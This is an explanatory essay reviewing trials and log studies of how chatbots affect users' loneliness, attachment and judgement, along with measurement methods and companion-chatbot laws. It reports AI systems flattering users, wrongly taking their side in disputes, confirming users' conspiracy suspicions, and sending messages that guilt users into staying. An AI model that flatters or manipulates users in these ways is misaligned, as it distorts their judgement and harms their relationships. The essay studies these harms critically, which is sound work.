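The protests over GPT-4o showed that some users had become attached to it, but not whether months of talking to it had helped or harmed them. The best evidence comes from experiments lasting three to six weeks. They have found little or no average effect on well-being, although people given a warmer chatbot grew more attached to it. Flattery has clearer effects. A single flattering conversation can make people surer that they were right in a quarrel, and people tend to like a chatbot more when it flatters them.

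### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants got a special ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned a type of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, while others got a daily question that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal.

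At the end, 981 people answered questions about loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The table gives the estimated differences between groups:

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
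| Personal against open-ended topics | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These differences are tiny. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so a change of 0.04 is about a twentieth of that.

These results are also less reliable than they look, because the researchers adjusted for how long each person used ChatGPT, which itself depended on the version they were given. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with typical users of the engaging voice, which undoes part of the randomisation. The firmest result is that the engaging voice increased daily use by about 40% compared with text.

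The trial also can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely, because every participant used it. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising with other people, but holidays or the season could explain both. Of the 2,539 people who joined, 61% didn't finish, so the results may not apply to people who disliked the experience enough to quit.

### Are heavy users worse off because of the chatbot?

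Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use. This is the trial's best-known finding, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT. A man whose relationship ends in the second week may feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for what happened to them during the month.

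The researchers could have separated cause from effect by randomly assigning half the participants to use ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day instead of five. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so we can learn little from the trial about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

OpenAI studied heavier users in a companion analysis of its own logs, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used software to search more than three million conversations for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. They also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months.

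Even among these heavy users, the majority showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across users would hide this group, much as an average hid the heaviest users of Instagram.

For most of the people Phang and colleagues followed, emotional conversations became less common or stayed about as common, but for a small group they became more common. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy use usually leads to deeper emotional involvement. However, people entered the study on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode. Some were probably going through an unusual period and would have returned to their normal habits anyway.

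### A chatbot that tries to be a friend

A stronger design randomises how the chatbot behaves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) worked with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They found a pattern in its internal calculations that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings or taking a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions of the model, from very cold (−1) to very warm (+1).

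They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones:

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful, whole month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
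| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

A company that tested warmth only on the first day would have measured an advantage almost three times as large as the one that remained after four weeks, and it would have missed the attachment. In a separate group of people who had just one conversation, the warm versions made no detectable difference to their wish for AI companionship a month later.

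The estimate for emotional health is precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. For comparison, quitting Facebook for six weeks had an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. But the chatbot trial compared a warm chatbot with a cold one, so the estimate wouldn't include any harm or benefit common to both.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder when conversations ended. They call this pattern a signal of dependency, and 23% of participants showed it. About one more person developed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discussed emotional topics instead of politics. But "dependency" may be too strong, because much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access.

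Emotional conversations brought no clear benefit. After a month, people assigned to them had slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, and about the same emotional health as people who had talked to the chatbot only once. So the political conversations may have helped a little, and the emotional ones may have had no effect. The comparison with people who talked to the chatbot once is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

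Very warm versions put people off. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting of about +0.5, so a developer who adjusted a chatbot's warmth to get the best ratings would end up close to the setting that produces the most attachment. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at +0.28.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models approve of what users have done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had decided that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Newer models have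 replaced many of those tested, such as GPT-4o, so these rates may be out of date.

The effect of flattery on people is less likely to have changed. In two experiments, participants imagined that they were in a dispute and read an AI's reply, which either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In a third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving AI for eight rounds. They then rated how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, from 1 to 7:

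| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the AI's tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an approving one. A friendlier tone did not change these effects, and nor did telling people that the reply came from an AI.

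Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher for quality. In the live conversations, they were 13% more likely to say they would come back to the AI with similar questions. So an A/B test based on ratings or return visits would have favoured the version that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral group, so the gap could arise because approval made people more stubborn or because disapproval made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues say they compared the two extremes because people often took neutral replies as approval. It is also hard to say how much harm the live conversations did. Other people had judged the participant to be in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real ones. A woman may be right not to apologise to a partner who bullies her. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, so we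 don't know how many people went on to repair their relationships.

#### Three weeks of flattery

A later, longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), included a neutral AI. It randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those assigned an AI discussed a personal matter with it every other day for three weeks.

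People who used the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The flattering group spent no less time with other people. Both groups felt better understood by other people than by the AI, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the flattering group, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

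The researchers suggest that friends seem less satisfying once a chatbot offers understanding without effort. Their statistics fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they randomly assigned flattery, not the feeling of being understood. They had also labelled satisfaction with social contact as exploratory before the study began, so the finding needs to be replicated.

A separate experiment with 1,099 people did include a neutral group. After one conversation about a conflict, people who talked to a flattering AI blamed the other person no more than people who talked to a neutral one, and were just as able to see the other side. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving replies. However, the two studies measured different things, and someone can feel less inclined to apologise without blaming the other person more.

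Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels and choose one to continue with. The flattering AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who preferred it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A company that gave everyone the most popular style would be ignoring the preferences of the 45% who chose one of the other two.

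### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, examined ordinary use, whereas experiments use volunteers and set topics. The researchers looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgements, or leading them to act against their values. In one common pattern, Claude confirmed a user's suspicion that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. In another, it wrote romantic messages that the user appeared to send unchanged.

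Anthropic used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Milder cases were much more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

These are mostly risks rather than actual harms. In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that a user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had written, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are higher, because people who regret something may never return to say so.

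Errors by the software could also make the rates too high. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that counts a "severe" rating as correct when a human would have said "moderate". Severe cases are so rare that if the software wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,500 as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.076%.

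#### How users rated them

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

When there were signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Users who had acted against their values, or taken on a moral judgement that wasn't theirs, gave far fewer. Thumbs ratings may therefore help evaluators find harms that users notice during the conversation, but conversations with harms they don't notice may be rated highly.

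People who want agreement may also be easier to please, so these ratings can't show that the risky answers caused the approval. Developers also don't have to train directly on raw ratings. Anthropic used 360 prompts designed to provoke risky replies to test one of the models that score Claude's answers during training. Choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't make risky replies much more or less common. That is better than rewarding them, but it means this part of the training didn't correct the problem.

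Among the rated conversations, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings.

### Companion apps

Apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which mainly offer companionship, can relieve loneliness for a while. Li and colleagues cite research in which people used a companion app for a week and, throughout that week, felt less lonely just after using it. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of how chatbots respond to emotionally attached users, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

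People can feel less lonely after each conversation with a chatbot without becoming less lonely over time. A lonely student might feel better after chatting every evening but have no more friends at the end of term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The trial found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, it would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, and most of the effects on well-being in this section are smaller than that.

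Observational studies have found mixed results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, found that sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, and linked this to less contact with other people. It is unclear which causes which, since losing touch with friends could lead someone to use the app more. The researchers also asked about companionship differently in the second survey, which makes changes in use harder to measure.

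Some users seem to be both less lonely and more dependent. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified "satisfied dependents", who reported lower loneliness but more problematic use. They would look like a success in a satisfaction survey. They are also vulnerable, because the company can change or withdraw the product. Replika users have described intense feelings of loss after such changes, as have some GPT-4o users.

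Companion apps can also send messages that discourage users from leaving, which Julian De Freitas and colleagues have studied. Such a message would look like an improvement in an A/B test if it led people to send a few more replies, even if they stayed out of guilt. Many people are already polite to chatbots. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI at the end, although it took extra time. To tell guilt from interest, a company could remove these messages for a random group of users and ask both groups the next day whether they had stayed longer than they wanted.

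An app's purpose may matter as much as its technology. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several universities of an AI tool designed to improve students' well-being. After six weeks, students with the tool scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings than the control group, and their loneliness had fallen faster. As in the experiments on quitting Facebook, participants' expectations may explain some of the benefit. Still, none of the trials of general chatbots produced a result nearly as good.

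### How many users are in trouble?

As mentioned earlier, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the signs appeared in 0.03% of messages. If these users send as many messages as the average user, about one in five of their messages shows the signs. If they send five times as many, about one in 25 does. The share of messages is much smaller than the share of people, just as Instagram's prevalence figures were much smaller than the share of users who had seen bullying.

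The share of users affected over a longer period depends on whether the same people are affected each week, as with Instagram's weekly survey. Over a year, it could be anywhere from 0.15% to about 7.5%, and OpenAI could narrow this range by following the same accounts. Its 2026 system cards don't update the estimate because they count bad answers rather than attached users.

In Anthropic's study, an estimated one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or a threat to the user's safety. This is a share of conversations, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's figure, which is a share of users.

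The two estimates show how many people could suffer if a new model handled such conversations badly, not how many a chatbot has already harmed. Among hundreds of millions of users, many would be in crisis even without a chatbot, and some of them may be getting help from it.

### What the studies leave out

None of these studies took a chatbot away from a large, randomly chosen group of regular users, as researchers did with Facebook and Instagram. The experiments gave a chatbot to volunteers, many of whom might never have chosen to discuss their feelings with one. A deactivation experiment would be harder to interpret for ChatGPT than for Instagram, because people also use ChatGPT for work. Someone who gave it up for a month might feel worse because she had to write reports without it. Researchers could ask people to stop only their personal conversations, and check that they didn't move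 those conversations to another chatbot.

The trials described here lasted six weeks at most. OpenAI followed some heavy users for up to three months, but its logs recorded what they said to ChatGPT, not how their lives were going. An effect on friendships could easily take longer to appear. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people were less satisfied with their social contact after three weeks but hadn't reduced it, and the trial ended too soon to show whether they would.

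The main trials were also run on adults, whose average age in Fang and colleagues' trial was almost 40. Ibrahim and colleagues cite figures showing that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for personal support. The effects on teenagers could be larger or smaller, and we can't tell which from results for adults.

Finally, outsiders have little access to chatbot logs. The two largest studies of real conversations came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which analysed their own products and decided what to publish. Both companies released the instructions they gave their rating software, so other researchers can use the same methods on conversations that volunteers donate. But people who are ashamed of how much they depend on a chatbot are unlikely to donate their conversations. To count them, independent researchers would need a random sample of the company's logs, with protections for users' privacy.

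## Which measurements carry over from feeds to chatbots?

Independent researchers can't draw a random sample of chatbot logs, but the companies can, and they also decide which version of the model each user gets. They could therefore use most of the tools that would have helped on social media:

| Tool | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experience surveys | With changes | Users often like flattery, so the questions have to cover life outside the chat |
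| Long holdouts | Yes, if the holdout's model stays frozen | Users rarely affect each other's answers |
| Time-away experiments | With changes | Giving up a chatbot also means giving up help with work |
| Tail analysis (studying the worst-affected few) | Yes, at a cost to privacy | Serious trouble is rare, and the evidence is in private conversations |
| Test accounts | Yes, and they work better | A company can generate whole conversations before launch |
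| Tracking of producers | No | The model writes the answers, so the company has to track its training instead |
| Red lines | Yes, with much larger tests | The worst outcomes are too rare for a small launch test |

### Harm that builds up over many conversations

A feed mixes posts by many people, while a chatbot's answers all come from one model and each can build on the last. Li and colleagues argue that tests which judge answers one at a time therefore miss harm that accumulates. Their example is a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and none breaks a rule. Over several sessions, though, the chatbot may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep offering them, making it harder for the user to consider alternatives.

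Suppose two chatbots each wrongly take a user's side in 5 of 100 answers. The first chatbot's five errors are about unrelated subjects, while the second's are all about the user's sister. A test that scores each answer separately would give both chatbots the same score, but the second is much more likely to damage a relationship.

Li and colleagues suggest several reasons a chatbot might influence people more than a feed does. It can write a reply to fit the user's latest objection, while a feed mostly chooses among existing posts. People tell it about their fears and relationships, which a feed has to infer from clicks. If it has a memory, it can carry a mistaken assumption from one session to the next. Because the same assistant may help with work, shopping and a marriage, what it infers in one setting can affect its advice in another.

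These are hypotheses. Li and colleagues stress that their comparison with social media doesn't prove that repeated chatbot use is harmful, and that repetition can also help people learn or get support. The three-week trial of flattery described earlier is some of the best direct evidence, and it found only a modest fall in satisfaction with other people. Li and colleagues' argument is much stronger as a criticism of the tests than as evidence of harm. Even if a chatbot did well on every answer, a test that scores answers one at a time wouldn't show whether using it for six months is good or bad for people.

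Chatbots may also harm people who never use them. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, point out that flattery can affect how a user treats a partner or friend. A survey of users would miss this, since someone who has wrongly blamed her sister may be content. Researchers running a trial could ask participants to name a friend or relative willing to answer questions too.

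### Simulated users

The results from Facebook's test accounts depended on what real people were posting, so a suicide bombing could change them. A chatbot company can have software play the user and produce thousands of long conversations before anyone outside the company has tried the model. It can also repeat a conversation with one detail changed.

Li and colleagues suggest varying the order in which a user reveals things, the pauses between sessions, the memory settings and whether the user disagrees. A company could simulate a user who complains about her sister in five sessions over a month, and run the whole series once with memory on and once with it off. If the chatbot grows more certain that the sister is to blame in the first run but not the second, the memory feature helps cause that change.

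Suppose the old model ends up endorsing an unfounded suspicion in 10% of such conversations and the new one in 13%. Detecting this difference would take about 1,800 conversations with each model, by the formula used for Instagram's survey. The company should count conversations rather than individual answers, because answers within the same conversation tend to resemble each other.

Simulated users can show how a chatbot behaves, but not how it affects people. As Li and colleagues note, a simulated user acting distressed or dependent is not evidence that a person would become so. Simulated users may also behave unrealistically, which could be one reason OpenAI's simulated and live tests of GPT-5.6 gave different results. A company could check for this by running the simulation on several past models and seeing whether the ones that did worst also had the most bad conversations with real users.

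### Surveys, holdouts and time away

Instagram could ask users whether they had been bullied, because people usually know when that has happened. People may not notice when a chatbot flatters them, and may enjoy it if they do, so a chatbot survey should ask about events outside the chat. It could ask whether the user has acted on the chatbot's advice in the past seven days and regretted it, or has put off talking to a friend or doctor because she talked to the chatbot instead. If the company randomly assigns users to different models and asks each group these questions, it can compare the groups' answers without having to work out whether the chatbot caused each event.

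Long holdouts need less adjustment. Facebook's became less informative over time because publishers changed what they posted for everyone. A chatbot's answer to one person rarely affects what another person gets, so users who stay on the old model for six months remain a fair comparison. The company has to freeze the old model, though, because training it on ratings from all users would gradually expose the holdout to the new version's effects. Keeping an old model running costs money, and the people who use it miss any improvements.

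Google's method for measuring ads blindness is useful for chatbots with memory. A company could turn memory on for one random group and off for another, wait six months, then turn it off for both. If people in the first group still ask for reassurance more often than people in the second, they have formed a habit that outlasted the feature.

A time-away experiment should pause only personal conversations, so that people can still use the chatbot for work. The company can also test a change to one feature, such as the chatbot's warmth.

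Time spent is also hard to interpret when people use chatbots for useful work, because a better model can reduce it or increase it. A better coding model might fix a bug in one answer where the old model needed three, or it might encourage a programmer to attempt a bigger project and spend twice as long on it. A company should therefore separate time by purpose and watch for specific warning signs, such as a rise in personal conversations after midnight among the heaviest users.

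### Finding rare cases in private conversations

An average across all users hides a small group in trouble just as easily on a chatbot as on Instagram. But finding those users by reading what they write may intrude more on their privacy on a chatbot. Much of what Facebook's reviewers read was already visible to other people, while a chatbot user may be discussing an illness or an affair they have told nobody else about.

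Software can do most of the reading, but when the sign is rare, many of the people it flags may not have shown it. Suppose 0.15% of a million users show a serious sign, and the software finds all 1,500 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 2,500 people, 40% of them by mistake. If staff read every flagged conversation, they will read private conversations of about 1,000 people who never showed the sign.

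Li and colleagues warn that studying patterns over time must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. They recommend collecting little data, keeping it briefly and asking for consent. To compare two models, a company needs only a count for each group, so software could record the totals and discard the rest. Staff could check the software's accuracy by reading conversations from users who had agreed to this. Helping a particular person in danger, however, requires knowing who that person is.

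### Training in place of publishers

A general chatbot has no publishers to adapt to a formula, but training on users' ratings plays a similar part.

The training happens before launch, so the company doesn't have to wait months for a complaint like BuzzFeed's. It can give every version of the model the same few thousand prompts and record how often each one flatters. It can also train several small versions with different weights on the thumbs ratings. If flattery rises from 10% to 15% as the weight doubles, the ratings are probably the cause. The company would need to keep the prompts out of its training data and replace them regularly, or the model might learn to do well only on those prompts.

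The old method of tracking what publishers write still suits apps where users create characters for other people to talk to. If the app promotes characters by the number of messages they get, creators have a motive to make them clingy or provocative, just as publishers have a motive to provoke reactions, so the company should track what the creators write.

### Testing a new model against a red line

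A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million weekly users. Each week, 0.15% of them show a serious warning sign, such as saying that they have stopped seeing friends because the chatbot is enough. The rate matches OpenAI's 2025 estimate for signs of emotional attachment. If a new version raises it to 0.18%, another 30,000 people will show such a sign each week.

The company tries the new version on 20,000 users and compares them with 20,000 on the old one. It can expect about 36 people with the sign in the first group and 30 in the second. Differences that large often arise by chance, so the test has only about an 11% chance of detecting the rise. By the usual formula, the company would need about 287,000 users per group for an 80% chance. If the software wrongly flags one user in 1,000, as in the earlier example, it would need about 460,000.

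Now suppose the company sets a red line before the test. The new version goes to everyone only if the data rule out a rise of 0.03 percentage points. A safety executive has a week to decide, and if nobody decides, the old version stays. Here are possible results for a different new version, which looks only slightly worse than the old one:

| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Users per group | 20,000 | 500,000 |
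| Users with the sign, old version | 30 | 750 |
| Users with the sign, new version | 32 | 800 |
| Estimated rise, in percentage points | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Range of plausible effects | −0.07 to +0.09 | −0.005 to +0.025 |
| Does it pass the red line? | No | Yes |

The estimates are the same, but only the large test can rule out a rise of 0.03 points. Under the laxer rule that most companies use for safety checks, the model would also have passed the small test, because that test's range includes zero. Even the large test can't rule out a rise of 0.025 points, which would affect 25,000 more people a week, so the company should have to explain publicly why it accepts that risk.

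A big test also exposes more people to a model that may be worse. If the true rate is 0.18%, half a million users on the new version would include about 150 extra people with the sign each week, compared with 30,000 after a full launch. The company can reduce the risk by starting with simulated users and then a small group, to catch any large problem before the big test.

A company without a million users to spare has other options. All of these tests would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one-fifth:

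| Test | Rates compared | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| All users for one week | 0.15% and 0.18% | 287,000 |
| All users for four weeks, with different people showing the sign each week | 0.60% and 0.72% | 71,000 |
| Only users who showed the sign in the previous three months | 3% and 3.6% | 13,900 |
| All users for one week, counting a milder sign | 5% and 6% | 8,100 |

Each shortcut can fail. Measuring for four weeks adds little if the same people show the sign every week. Testing only previous cases misses anyone who develops the problem because of the new version. A milder sign, such as saying goodnight to the chatbot, is useful only if it rises and falls with the serious one. The company would have to check that on earlier versions. A holdout that covers several updates can detect their combined effect even when each update's effect is too small to detect alone.

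### Advertising and subscriptions

Whether a company wants to run such tests depends partly on how it makes money. Suppose each answer costs a company 1 cent to produce. It can show ads that earn 2 cents per answer, or charge $20 a month. An update makes the chatbot more flattering, so people send more messages and are slower to cancel:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a month | 1,000 | 1,500 |
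| Monthly profit from a user who sees ads | $10 | $15 |
| Monthly profit from a subscriber | $10 | $5 |
| Average months before a subscriber cancels | 10 | 25 |
| Total profit from a subscriber | $100 | $125 |

A chatbot company funded by ads earns more when people send more messages. Under a subscription, each extra message costs the company money, so it has less reason to prolong conversations, but it can still gain from emotional attachment that keeps people subscribed longer. An ad-funded chatbot needs a guardrail on unwanted use, while a company that sells subscriptions should also check whether people keep paying because the chatbot is useful or because they would feel guilty about leaving. A company may also want more users to attract investors.

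Ads can also affect a chatbot's advice. If someone says she can't sleep, the chatbot may recommend a sponsored mattress when she should see a doctor. The company can test for this by asking the same questions with and without a sponsor and comparing the answers. Li and colleagues say that a hidden incentive behind advice calls for disclosure or a change to the system's goal.

### What companies have to report

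By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine start in 2027. All twelve require companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Only some of the laws require figures or outside checks:

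| Law | What the company must provide | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals, and its protocols | A state office, which publishes the data | In force; reporting starts in July 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Yearly number of crisis referrals, and its protocols | The public, on the company's website | Starts in 2027 |
| Washington | Similar information | The public, online | Starts in 2027 |
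| California, Adam's Law | Risk assessments before release, and independent audits | The attorney general receives the audit findings | Starts in January 2027; most duties begin in July |

Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* describes the Oregon and Washington requirements, and the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* gives an annual deadline of 31 December.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose 50,000 users are in crisis each year and a chatbot detects and refers 60% of them, or 30,000. If better software raises detection to 90%, referrals rise to 45,000, and the chatbot looks more dangerous even though it has improved. An earlier draft of SB 243, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have counted how often the company detected suicidal thoughts. It would also have measured the chatbot's own behaviour by counting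 how often it raised the subject of suicide itself. The final law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), replaced both counts with the number of referrals and bars companies from including anything else in the report. None of the three yearly reports has to cover emotional reliance.

Adam's Law comes closer to a launch test. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The law will require companies that let children use their chatbots to assess risks such as severe psychological harm before releasing a new or substantially modified version (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Since the assessment comes before release, companies will probably rely on simulated users and data from earlier versions.

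The law also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable steps against excessive flattery and manipulative answers that foster reliance, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The law strictly limits targeted advertising to children in chats. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the measure.

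Proving that flattery is excessive may require evidence from inside the company. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analyses a June draft that defined sycophancy as validating a user with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. A company's own A/B test of return visits could help establish that effect, so a company might prefer not to run one unless auditors insist. The draft would have kept audit reports confidential but given researchers access to anonymised data.

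New York's newest law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026, will instead ban twelve kinds of unsafe feature in companion chatbots for under-18s, starting on 1 January (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The attorney general can sue for damages or ask for a chatbot to be shut down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Levy also reports that Congress has done little and that eight states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws.

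According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, recent laws from nearly a dozen states require crisis protocols, but none sets a threshold at which a chatbot must end a conversation. That may be sensible, because cutting off someone in crisis could make things worse, but a threshold for stopping a chatbot's launch wouldn't carry that risk.

The figures also depend on which products count as companions. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it probably covers some general assistants as well as apps such as Replika. But *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write rules that exempt some of their key products. If general assistants were exempt, the figures would leave out people like the GPT-4o users who became attached to ChatGPT.

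China has regulated attachment more directly. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the authorities named emotional dependency as a risk, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. An article in Just Security argues that the United States should also treat dependency as a risk for people of all ages, instead of concentrating on children and suicide.

### Are assistants too useful for the comparison?

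Comparing chatbots to feeds is misleading when it comes to time limits, because a chatbot can explain a diagnosis or fix a program, while a feed mostly fills time. Adam's Law imposes time limits on children, and its June draft set the daily limit at two hours. A student who spends three hours revising chemistry with a chatbot would reach the same limit as one who spends three hours telling it that nobody else understands him. Li and colleagues say that the length of a conversation isn't the safety question, and that limiting it wouldn't address many of the ways a chatbot might do harm.

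But the objection is not a reason to skip the measurements. Feeds have benefits too, and many people had to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. A chatbot may also help some people and harm others, and saving a programmer an hour of work doesn't help a lonely man who has stopped answering his friends' calls.

A company can often provide a benefit without the harm that came with it, and in those cases the benefit doesn't justify the harm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmer chatbots made people more attached, but participants found them no more helpful over the month. OpenAI kept a flattering model in 2025 for its gains in maths and coding, then later released models that flattered less and were still better at both. A company can test whether a benefit depends on a harm by giving two groups the same model with different instructions about tone, then comparing how many tasks people finish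 and how attached they become.

The benefits of a new model affect how much testing is reasonable. If it gives better medical advice, a three-month delay keeps that advice from users. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence should match the product's role, so a tool that only corrects spelling needs far less study than one that remembers a user's problems and advises her every night. A general assistant can do both, so a company could release its coding improvements at once and hold back changes to memory and personality until the longer test is finished.
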